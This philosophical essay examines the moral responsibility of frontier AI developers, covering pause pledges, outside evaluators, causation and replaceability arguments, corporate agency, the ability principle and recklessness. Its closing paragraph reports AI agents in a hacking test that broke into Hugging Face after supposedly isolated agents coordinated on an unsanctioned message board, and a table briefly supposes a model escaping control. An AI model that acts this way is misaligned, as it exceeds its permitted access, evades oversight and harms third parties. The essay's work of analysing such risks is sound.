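The third version of Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will delay its own work as needed to match them. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which does not commit it to pausing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI used their freedom to pause when they halted some work later that year.

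A conditional promise binds once its condition is met. If I say I will drive you to the airport provided my car is mended, and the garage mends it, I have to drive you. Conditions like Anthropic's, however, limit how much the promise protects. A single careless rival close behind would cancel both promises to delay, so the public would lose this protection when it was most at risk. Anthropic also acknowledges that it would usually have to judge the state of its competitors from incomplete evidence.

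The better reading of such a promise is that Anthropic did promise the public something, but much less than before. If the promise were only an offer to the other companies to behave well as long as they do, the leading developers could privately agree to release one another from their promises, and nobody else could complain. That is hard to believe of a policy that a company publishes to reassure the people its products might kill.

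Anthropic has promised to hold back when it has a clear lead. OpenAI's Charter contains roughly the reverse promise, to stop competing when OpenAI is behind a suitable rival. If Anthropic took the lead and OpenAI regarded it as a safety-conscious project, the two promises would fit together rather well, since Anthropic would slow down and OpenAI would help it instead of overtaking it. This would require OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by its promise.

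### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Such pledges avoid several of the earlier problems, because people can see whether the evaluators have arrived, and a contract would give at least one outsider standing to complain if the company shut them out. Their value will depend on what the evaluators may look at and publish. OpenAI's pledge is less certain, because OpenAI promised to match Anthropic and may do less if Anthropic does.

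The evaluators could acquire duties of their own. The California Court of Appeal has considered whether a safety consultant hired by an employer owes a duty of care to the workers, a question the state's highest court had not decided. California follows section 324A, and Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* explains that someone who begins a course of action affecting another person's interests may be liable for careless omissions as well as careless acts. An evaluator who missed an obvious danger might face a claim from the people it harmed. That risk would encourage thorough work, but it might also deter good evaluators from taking the job.

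On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), and he had good grounds for saying so, since most promises people make to one another are binding even though they are unenforceable.

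The president also signed the accord, so the promise is firmer for having a promisee who plainly accepted it. But a promisee can also waive a promise, which makes this one easier to escape. If this president or a later one told the companies to drop their auditors, the companies could claim to have been released, which they could not do with a pledge on a website. However, a president can speak only for Americans, and a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people in other countries. To the extent that the companies signed to reassure the rest of the world, no president could release them from that promise.

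## Is a developer responsible if others would have built the same thing?

Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, and developers use a similar argument to justify building frontier AI at all. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

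Other people's choices bear on a developer's responsibility in two ways. Someone may later use the developer's model to cause a catastrophe, or others may be ready to build the same thing if the developer does not.

### Who else acts before a catastrophe

A developer trains a model, stores its weights and releases it. A rival may then copy the method, a thief may steal the weights, or a customer may use the model to plan an attack. The model may also do something nobody wanted.

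In English and American law, a later act can break the chain of causation between an earlier act and a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the later person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, without coercion, and for reasons the first person did not supply. They must also be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm. Recklessness is sometimes enough, but negligence is not. For example, a man sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side, lights the fuse and leaves. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion. On the standard view, the first man did not legally cause the guard's death.

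| Who acts later | Example | Does this break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser | A customer uses the model to plan a massacre | Usually, unless the developer had a duty to guard against it |
| Thief | A spy steals the weights and uses them in an attack | Usually, with the same exception |
| Rival developer | A competitor copies the method and releases a fatal system | Not if it was merely careless, but possibly if it was reckless |
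| AI system | The model escapes control and kills people | No |

On Porter and colleagues' view, an AI system cannot deserve blame, so it cannot break the chain of responsibility between the developer and the harm. Its aims also come from its training, so the developer supplied whatever motive it has. Loss of control, the catastrophe frontier developers most often warn about, is therefore the one in which nobody else takes over their responsibility.

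The rule about misusers and thieves seems too generous as a moral principle. The stranger's crime adds a second guilty person, but it doesn't make the man who planted the bomb any better. Some courts ask instead whether the first person could have foreseen the later act. A later crime reduces someone's responsibility much more when they had no reason to expect it. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not to blame for a stabbing unless the customer said he planned to stab someone.

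### Supplying the means

In their classic book on causation in law, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free and informed act makes whatever came before it a background condition rather than a cause. On their view, a company whose model gave a poisoner instructions did not cause the deaths.

The company still did something that contributed to the harms. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictator, who uses them to terrorise his people. The country has enabled the harm, and Barry thinks knowingly supplying the means is a particularly bad way of contributing. Other philosophers class enabling as a form of allowing. The classification matters because many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Warren Quinn argued that it takes much stronger reasons to override a person's right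 not to be harmed than their right to be helped.

A frontier developer can be in any of these positions. If its model attacks people without anyone's instruction, the developer comes closest to doing harm. If the model answers a poisoner's questions, the developer enables harm. If the developer notices a flaw in a rival's model and keeps quiet about it, it allows harm. Barry's view of enabling is the more convincing one for companies that sell access to a model, because they trained the model, put it on sale and were running it when it gave the advice.

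Barry explains that doers and enablers owe so much because a victim could tell them that she would be fine if they had not been around. But a victim could not say this to a developer if a rival would have sold the poisoner the same advice.

### Two fires

Courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. This *but-for test* is attractive because people care whether someone made a difference, but it gives absurd results when several causes would each have been enough to cause the harm.

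Suppose two people carelessly start fires that join and burn down a house. Either fire would have destroyed the house without the other, so by the but-for test neither was a cause. Now suppose one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. In this case, which lawyers and philosophers call *pre-emption*, the but-for test again clears both people, although the first fire plainly burned the house and the second did not.

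In 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, which counts any necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions as a cause. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that he built on the work of Hart and Honoré and of the philosopher John Mackie. In the case of the joined fires, the first fire, the dry timber, the wind and the presence of the house are enough for the house to be destroyed, even without the second fire. They would not be enough without the first fire, so it was a cause. The second fire was a cause for the same reason. But if one fire arrives after the other has destroyed the house, it is not a cause, because no sufficient set can include it when there is no house left to burn.

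Suppose one company's system kills everybody in March, and a rival's system would have done so in June. Only the first company caused the extinction, although the rival may have been just as reckless.

NESS, however, counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. Similarly, a factory that made a developer's chips would count as a cause of whatever the developer's models did. The test therefore shows that a developer remains causally responsible even if a rival would have built the same thing, but it cannot show how much blame the developer deserves.

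Developers who say that someone else would have built the same system also tend not to say when. Some courts count an act as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. If one company's system kills all eight billion people two years before a rival's would have, the company has taken two years of life from each of them, or 16 billion years in all. It has also taken away two years in which somebody might have found a way to prevent the disaster.

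The phrase "if we had not built it" is also unclear, because the company could instead have done nothing, paid for safety research or campaigned for a treaty. A company that compares building only with doing nothing has chosen the comparison that suits it best.

### "If we do not, someone worse will"

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of a well-known 1975 paper, opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that his country would do better not to do this research but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he does not. Bernard Williams had used a similar case against utilitarianism, in which George, a chemist, is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that a keener man will take it if he refuses.

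Glover, who gave great weight to consequences, did not dismiss the scientist's excuse that someone else would build the same thing. He pointed out that people who use it often overlook indirect effects, which he called spirals. Notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) illustrate these with a party that always loses. One more vote won't win it the election, but a falling vote total discourages other supporters, so even a vote for a party sure to lose may make some difference. A leading developer that gave up frontier work could affect its rivals' staff, investors and regulators in the same way.

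The assumption that someone else will step in is also often false. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once told people to assume that somebody would replace them, but Todd (2015) retreated from this in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, because skilled jobs that people turn down often stay empty. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so it may be even harder to fully replace a company than an employee. But a company that stopped would free its chips, staff and customers for its rivals. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, describes the same effect in carbon trading, where a person who emits a tonne less leaves permits for others to use, so total emissions fall by less than a tonne.

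Venkatesh points out that philosophers have mostly discussed acts with tiny effects, whereas George's work may have a large effect that someone else would have produced anyway. For voting, some philosophers multiply a small chance of making a difference by a large harm, but if George's replacement is certain, his chance of making a difference is zero. Venkatesh concludes that in that case, other considerations aside, a theory that judges acts only by the difference they make cannot condemn George for taking the job.

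Such a theory's implications are harder to accept in Frances Howard-Snyder's example. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an SS officer called Franz tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Hardly anyone would think better of Franz because Hans would have done it otherwise.

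In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tried to explain such cases by imagining two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each fatally. Neither makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they kill him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, and that the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If three developers would each have built the same fatal system, that group is all three, and none of them is excused because the others would have built it.

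Parfit did give replaceability some weight. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. Parfit could be one of the four, but if he leaves, a fifth person will take his place and he can save ten people elsewhere by himself. He should obviously leave. We readily accept "someone else will do it" as a reason to do good elsewhere, but Franz shows why we resist it as an excuse for doing harm.

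*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, makes the opposing case that if everyone else is determined to bring about a disaster whatever I do, there is no point in my refusing to join in, and the fault lies with them. This is fair when someone cannot influence the others. Developers are in a different position, because each one's work gives its competitors an excuse. OpenAI's founders could cite Google's work to justify their own, for example, and Google can now cite OpenAI's.

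In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) distinguishes *open* cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, from *closed* ones, where it is already settled. George's case is closed, because Williams stipulated that the research would go ahead without him. Nefsky thinks explaining why George should still refuse is a different problem from explaining why people should act when a disaster is avoidable. Frontier AI looks open, because Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work in 2026, which they could not have done if competition had settled everything. A developer that treats the outcome as closed is making a prediction, and its own conduct affects whether that prediction comes true.

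### Working the numbers

Suppose the risk that AI causes human extinction is 9.5 per cent if a company stays out of the field and 10 per cent if it enters. With eight billion people alive, its entry adds 40 million expected deaths. But if the company enters and everyone dies, there is a 19 in 20 chance that this would have happened anyway, assuming the company's entry never prevents extinction.

Suppose a more careful company is deciding whether to enter. If it stays out, a rival will build a system that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it enters, it will overtake the rival with a system that has a 9 per cent chance of doing so. Entering saves 80 million lives in expectation, but all the remaining risk then comes from the company's own system, so if everyone dies, the company will have killed them.

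The careful company also could not plead that the people its system killed would have died anyway. If the two systems would fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 9.1 per cent chance that the careful company saves everyone from the rival's system, and an 8.1 per cent chance that it kills everyone when the rival's system would have done no harm. The difference between these figures is the one-point improvement. If the careful company's system does kill everyone, the odds are nine to one that they would have lived had the company stayed out. Those odds would be lower if both systems were likely to share a flaw.

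Whether the company may build the technology depends mostly on how doing so changes the risk, because the company has to decide before anyone knows how things will turn out. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills nine patients in a hundred if ten in a hundred would die without it. If a patient dies on the table, the surgeon has caused the death but has done nothing wrong. The careful company can also argue that it is not sacrificing some people to save others, since each person's own chance of being killed falls from 10 to 9 per cent. It might not even count as a legal cause of the deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts do not treat an act that lowers the probability of a harm as a cause of it, even if the harm would not have happened without the act.

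But the surgeon's patient agreed to the operation, whereas nobody has agreed to the company's project, and most people might prefer that neither company build anything. Lowering the risk is therefore necessary to justify the project but not sufficient, and matching the rival's 10 per cent would certainly not be enough. Similarly, Frances Kamm argues that a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill five others, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

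Blame depends on what a company knew and why it acted. Unless it had some justification, the company that added half a point is to blame for entering, even if no catastrophe follows. The careful company may deserve no blame if it estimated the risks honestly and entered to reduce them. If its system killed people, it would still owe the victims an explanation, because the deaths would be attributable to it in Porter and colleagues' sense. So which company's system kills people matters for who has to answer for the deaths, but doesn't settle whether that company acted wrongly.

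Real companies do not have figures like these, because nobody can estimate the risk of extinction to within a percentage point. Every developer would also like to believe it is the careful one. A company and its critics could look at the same evidence and disagree about which of the two companies it resembles.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to find anyone responsible when many officials contribute to a government's decision. The same difficulty arises among organisations. An AI catastrophe might involve a developer, a rival that published a key method, a cloud provider that failed to notice a theft and the criminal who used the stolen model.

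Barry imagines ten people who independently tip waste into a river and fatally poison a woman called Sally. The waste from any five would have killed her, so no individual made a difference. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith thinks that individuals contribute to a harm only if they make a difference, and that an uncoordinated group cannot bear responsibility because it cannot act intentionally. Together, these claims would leave nobody responsible for Sally's death. Barry replies, more plausibly, that each of the ten has a stringent duty to compensate for it, and that we would scoff at a polluter who used the other nine as an excuse.

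Barry's view generally matches the law on people who act. Each person whose act helped to cause an injury can be liable for all of it. Courts are more lenient towards people who fail to act. Suppose that stopping thieves required both the developer's safeguards and the cloud provider's, and both companies neglected theirs. Each can say that its own safeguards would have been useless without the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts usually hold neither company liable in such cases. This is a bad rule for a dangerous industry, because a careless company would escape liability whenever its partner was careless too.

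Some contributions are tiny, such as a paper that makes training slightly cheaper. Glover argued that small contributions to a large harm still count, a view that Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) discusses as the principle of divisibility. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet all the villagers go just as hungry. The principle would hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. It is rarely needed to hold frontier developers responsible, because an increase of half a percentage point in the risk of extinction is already enormous.

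### Making it a race

Suppose the careful company has an even chance of finishing before its rival, that its own system has an 8 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the rival's has a 10 per cent chance. The company's entry lowers the overall risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, so it seems worthwhile. But if the rival responds by cutting its tests, and the chance that its system kills everyone rises to 12 per cent, the overall risk returns to 10 per cent. If the rival's figure rises to 13 per cent, the company's entry has increased the overall risk, even though its own system is safer than the rival's.

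The rival is to blame for cutting its tests. But a newcomer that could foresee those cuts has to count them among the effects of its entry. By the law's standard, a rival's negligence alone does not break the chain of causation.

Nefsky has an example that is more favourable to the newcomer. Villains open the locks on a canal to drown a man who cannot swim. A passer-by slips into the water to save him, and her body raises the water level imperceptibly, by too little to affect what happens to him. Nefsky thinks it absurd to say that she has taken part in the drowning. Developers who join the race to make it safer see themselves as this rescuer. Unlike hers, however, their contribution can affect the outcome, because a new competitor attracts investment, develops methods that others copy and gives rivals a reason to hurry.

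The AI industry's history shows how one company's entry can lead to another's. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI as another alternative. Nobody knows whether the risk would be lower if only Google had pursued the technology. But each new company could justify entering by pointing to the existing ones, and its entry gave others a reason to go faster.

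Competition can still excuse a developer to some degree. A company that has to match its rivals or close has fewer options than one with no rivals. Venkatesh compares such cases with the clothing trade, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose its orders to one that treats them worse. But pressure is a weaker excuse for people who helped to create it. English courts, for example, refuse the defence of duress to a man who joined a violent gang when he should have foreseen that its members might force him to commit crimes. OpenAI warned of a race in its 2018 Charter, so it could foresee the pressure it would later face, and every developer that entered later had clearer notice.

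Venkatesh suspects that such problems need a political and collective answer. If so, a developer that says it races only because others do should support rules that would slow every developer, and it should let outsiders check that it complies. If it lobbies against such rules, it helps maintain the competitive pressure it uses to excuse its own racing.

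## Do greater knowledge and power add to what a developer owes?

A frontier developer has far more influence over how AI develops than most people have, and many people think that such power brings extra duties. A strong swimmer, for example, can do more for a drowning child than a weak one, and may owe the child more as a result. This idea is easy to confuse with capacity responsibility, one of Hart's four senses of responsibility, but Hart meant the mental powers that make someone answerable for their conduct at all. Nearly every adult has those powers, whereas people differ much more in their capacity to prevent harm.

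With companies, even the mental powers are in dispute, because a company has no mind in any obvious sense.

### Can a company be a responsible agent?

Porter and colleagues treat a firm's agency as reducible to that of its staff, which lets people blame the firm. Other philosophers think a company is an agent in its own right. Peter French made the best-known early case for this in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, with a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. When managers follow this structure, their separate votes and signatures become a decision that the company makes for its own reasons, which may differ from the managers' private ones. Critics replied that people in companies seldom follow the chart when they make decisions.

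Christian List and Philip Pettit rely less on the chart. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) defines an intentional agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and pursues those goals based on what it represents. Even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way. List thinks that firms really are intentional agents because economists cannot explain what firms do without attributing beliefs and goals to them. To be held responsible, an agent must also be able to make moral judgments about its choices and act on those judgments. It needs the relevant information, or reasonable access to it, and control over what it does. A company with a board, a safety team and a procedure for blocking releases could meet these conditions, while a stampeding crowd does not.

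List also argues that a group's responsibility is more than the sum of its members' responsibility. One of his examples, about a court with three judges, applies equally well to an AI company. Suppose a three-person committee will release a model only if the model was tested thoroughly, its filters work and its weights are secure. The committee decides each point by majority vote.

| | Tests thorough? | Filters work? | Weights secure? | Safe to release? |
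|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the committee follows its three votes |

The company releases the model although nobody on the committee thinks it is safe. If people die, each member can truthfully say that she never believed the company should release it. An individualist can reply that all three knew how the procedure worked and could have refused to go along with the result. This reply is good for three people in one room but weaker for a large company where the people who answer the separate questions may never meet.

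List borrows a case from Pettit. Almost two hundred people died in 1987 when the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank. An inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the operating company, but no court convicted anyone. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed because English law at the time required a guilty senior manager whose fault could be attributed to it. List admits that having no individual to blame does not prove that a company can be blamed, since some disasters are nobody's fault.

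The philosopher Manuel Velasquez has long argued that only people can be blamed. On his view, responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body they directly control. A company has no such body, and *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* concludes that blaming it violates the principles behind blame and punishment. *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Velasquez 2003) adds that companies have only "as-if" intentions, as when we say a river is trying to reach the sea.

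Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) put the objection as a dilemma. If the people who brought about a company's act are morally responsible for it, the company is excused. If none of them is responsible, it does not follow that the company is responsible. List would accept the second claim. The first is less convincing, because one party's blame does not reduce another's, just as a robber is no less guilty for having a getaway driver.

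Another objection is that a collective, such as the International Monetary Fund, cannot deserve to suffer (Haksar 1998, *Moral agents*). This is a good reason not to punish companies just to make them suffer. But a company can still have duties, break them, pay compensation and lose its licence.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit defends a shorter argument, that corporations are "conversable" agents, roughly ones we can reason with and hold to their word, and that such agents are fit to be held responsible. Frontier developers fit that description well, since they publish policies, give reasons for changing them and make promises in their own names. A company that asks the public to rely on its word cannot easily deny that it can have duties. Velasquez could still say that those duties belong to its directors, but somebody would have to carry them out either way.

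### The argument from ability

Before a release, only a developer's staff and the testers they invite can examine a new model. The developer decides who may use it and can usually restrict it or switch it off. The developer also holds the internal test results and the records of attempted misuse, and outsiders see only what it chooses to share. According to the *ability principle*, those best able to prevent a harm have the greatest duty to do so, which would give frontier developers extensive duties to prevent harm from their models.

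The principle is familiar from the decades-long debate over who should cut emissions and who should pay for adapting to climate change. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands*, apply five principles from that debate to AI. Effectiveness assigns the work to whoever will achieve most, and equality gives everyone the same share or aims at an equal result. Desert depends on who caused the problem, need on who is most vulnerable, and ability on who has the knowledge, money and power to act. Persson and Hedlund mainly ask what ordinary citizens and consumers owe, but they conclude that effectiveness, desert and ability all point towards companies, governments and other large institutions.

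They also find that ability matters whichever principle one prefers, because nobody can have a duty to do something they cannot do. "Can" does not generally imply "ought", since being able to build something is no reason to build it. But they think the inference has some force once people agree that a task needs doing and are asking only who should do it. Anyone who can help should then help, unless the burden on them would be unreasonable.

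The comparison with climate change fails in several ways. Rich countries have already emitted billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, and scientists can estimate each country's share, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and nobody has a unit for measuring how much each company adds to the risk of one. Persson and Hedlund therefore base desert on creating risks or potential benefits instead of on past harm. The change is sensible, but it makes desert resemble the duties people have because they created a danger, so the climate debate adds less to the case against developers than it first seems to.

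Guiding AI is partly a privilege, whereas cutting emissions is mostly a burden, which is why many people would exempt poor countries from it. Persson and Hedlund argue that it makes no sense to give people a responsibility while denying them a say, so excusing vulnerable people from responsibility for AI could also exclude them from decisions about it. By the same reasoning, telling developers that they have the greatest responsibility may strengthen their claim to decide. A developer can avoid this danger by using its knowledge to inform governments and the public instead of deciding for them, much as Edward Teller proposed for the hydrogen bomb.

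The step from "can" to "ought" also depends on people agreeing about the task. Most governments accept that emissions should fall, but there is no comparable agreement about AI. Some people want developers to make frontier models safer, and others want them to stop training such models. A company can be unusually able to do either, and the ability principle doesn't determine which it should do.

Some people who work on AI accept a version of the principle. For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people at companies, research institutions, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. They report that the interviewees disagreed about how to share responsibility for making AI safe and democratic, but saw influence as an important basis for sharing it.

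### A survey of 272 experts

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), asked 272 experts in 37 countries who should deal with 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

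For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, received similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power or data received comparatively low ratings.

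Saeri and colleagues also applied a demanding test of agreement, which required at least 90 per cent of the ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to match it. The ratings of general-purpose developers passed for most risks.

These figures cannot show why the experts held developers responsible. The survey's definition of responsibility combined three things: how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk (obligation), how far it had the necessary skills and resources (capability), and how far it contributed to the harm (causal influence). Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about these separately. An expert could therefore give developers a 5 because they make the dangerous systems, because they alone know how to fix them, or because addressing the risks is their job.

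The experts' comments suggest they had different reasons. One rated developers highly because their design decisions directly affect what the systems do, which is mostly a point about causation. Another compared them to social media platforms and called them "the best point of intervention", which is a point about ability. A third held that governments had even more responsibility than companies because protecting the public is ultimately their job, which is a point about role.

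Using the survey as evidence for the ability principle would also be circular, because the survey's definition of responsibility already included capability. An expert who followed that definition had to rate capable actors higher, whether or not she thought ability creates duties. The survey does show that many specialists expect developers to act. But most of them live in Europe or North America, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

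### Who else is able to help?

Developers share power over frontier AI with other actors. A government can forbid a release, and the few companies that make advanced chips can refuse to sell them to a reckless customer. If ability creates duties, these actors have them too. A duty that falls on everyone equally able to act is general under the test for special obligations, so ability alone cannot give a developer a special obligation.

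A developer still cannot excuse itself by pointing to the government. If two adults are standing beside a pond when a child falls in, neither may walk away just because the other is there. Ability gives one of them more reason to go in first only if he swims better. But if one of them pushed the child in, people would expect him to go first, even if he were a slightly worse swimmer.

The surveyed experts gave low ratings to suppliers of computing power and data. Chip makers have great power over which companies can train frontier models, so experts who considered power alone should have rated these suppliers higher. Perhaps the experts cared more about who designs the dangerous system. But they may instead have thought that a chip maker cannot tell a safe training run from a dangerous one, or they may have been thinking of data suppliers, which have much less power.

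A developer's advantage in ability can also fade. If outside evaluators get full access to a model, or a government institute learns to test models better than their makers do, the developer may no longer be best placed to find flaws. Under the ability principle, its share of the work would then shrink, but its duty as the model's creator would stay the same.

A developer often knows more than everyone else only because it keeps its results secret. Its ability to help then does support a special obligation, because that ability results from something it did. Suppose a man takes the only lifebelt on a pier and locks it in his hut. If somebody falls into the sea, he must throw the belt or hand over the key, because he has made himself the only person able to help. A developer that keeps its test results secret must likewise deal with the dangers they reveal or pass the results to someone who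 can. It may have good reasons not to publish them, since a description of a weakness can help an attacker, but it could still give them to a government in confidence.

### Staying ignorant

If a company's duties grow with what it knows and can do, it could, perversely, reduce them by running fewer tests or dismissing its safety researchers.

List's account rules out the simplest version of this manoeuvre, because an agent is fit to be held responsible if it has reasonable access to the relevant information, even if it never looks. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility by declining to run a cheap test. Persson and Hedlund add that ability can change, so people who ought to take on a responsibility may first have to acquire the means to carry it out. They were thinking of citizens who know little about AI, whom governments may also have to help, but the point is even more convincing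 for a company that can hire the people it needs.

To prevent the problem, List also suggests that the law should grant a powerful organisation its charter or operating licence only after it shows that it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company lacked such procedures, it should never have been allowed to run ferries. An AI company could fail to qualify if its engineers had no way to report a bad test result to the people who decide on releases.

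None of this explains why the developer in particular should have to find out. A university laboratory might have the skill and equipment to look for the same flaw, but its researchers do nothing wrong by studying something else. The developer has to look because it is making the model and intends to use or sell it. The ability principle can therefore deal with deliberate ignorance only when combined with the duties of creators.

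Greater ability can make a creator's duty more demanding. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models, and one has five hundred safety researchers while the other has ten. The larger company should run tests that the smaller one cannot, and if it finds a flaw that affects both models, it should tell its rival. But the smaller company cannot justify releasing its model after weaker tests by saying it did all it could. It knew how few researchers it had when it decided to train the model, and the people its model might kill are in just as much danger.

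## Is it reckless to build something that might cause human extinction?

A company that releases a powerful model after weak tests risks other people's lives. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was in effect accusing them of recklessness, which criminal lawyers define more precisely than moral philosophers usually do.

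Many American states base their definitions of recklessness on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*). Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. Oregon's version similarly requires a "gross deviation" from ordinary standards of care (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025).

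A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that awareness of the risk is judged subjectively, so the defendant must actually have known of it, while justification is judged objectively. A defendant who sincerely believed the risk was justified is still reckless if a reasonable person would not have taken it. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a company with endangering humanity, but the definition is just as useful for deciding whether the company deserves blame.

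### What developers know

The heads of several frontier developers have said publicly that their work might end in catastrophe. In July 2023 Dario Amodei guessed that things would go really well but put the risk that they would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", Fortune (2023) reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gave his estimate in June 2025 as 10 to 25 per cent. The same article reported that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally against it. Asked for the probability of doom that September, Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

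Their more recent statements are no less alarmed. In January 2026 Amodei warned in an essay that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely (summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Sam Altman said in September that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (reported in Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

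Some of these figures are not estimates of extinction. Things can go "really badly" without killing everyone, and Scribner notes that people use "doom" for anything from extinction to a loss of control over society. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he thought the risk from present models was low.

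The estimates are also guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, says any such number is a gut feeling. But a guess is enough to make someone aware of a risk. A man who finds a pistol and guesses there is a one in ten chance it is loaded must not point it at a stranger and pull the trigger, and his lack of statistics would be no defence.

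A cynic might say the companies don't believe their own warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If the companies' leaders were insincere, they might escape the charge of recklessness, but only by admitting that they had frightened the public to sell a product. Coxon, however, says executives choose sensible phrases for the press and express more fear in private.

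In July 2026 developers got a more specific warning of the danger. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described a swarm of 700 agents that hacked another company to solve a problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

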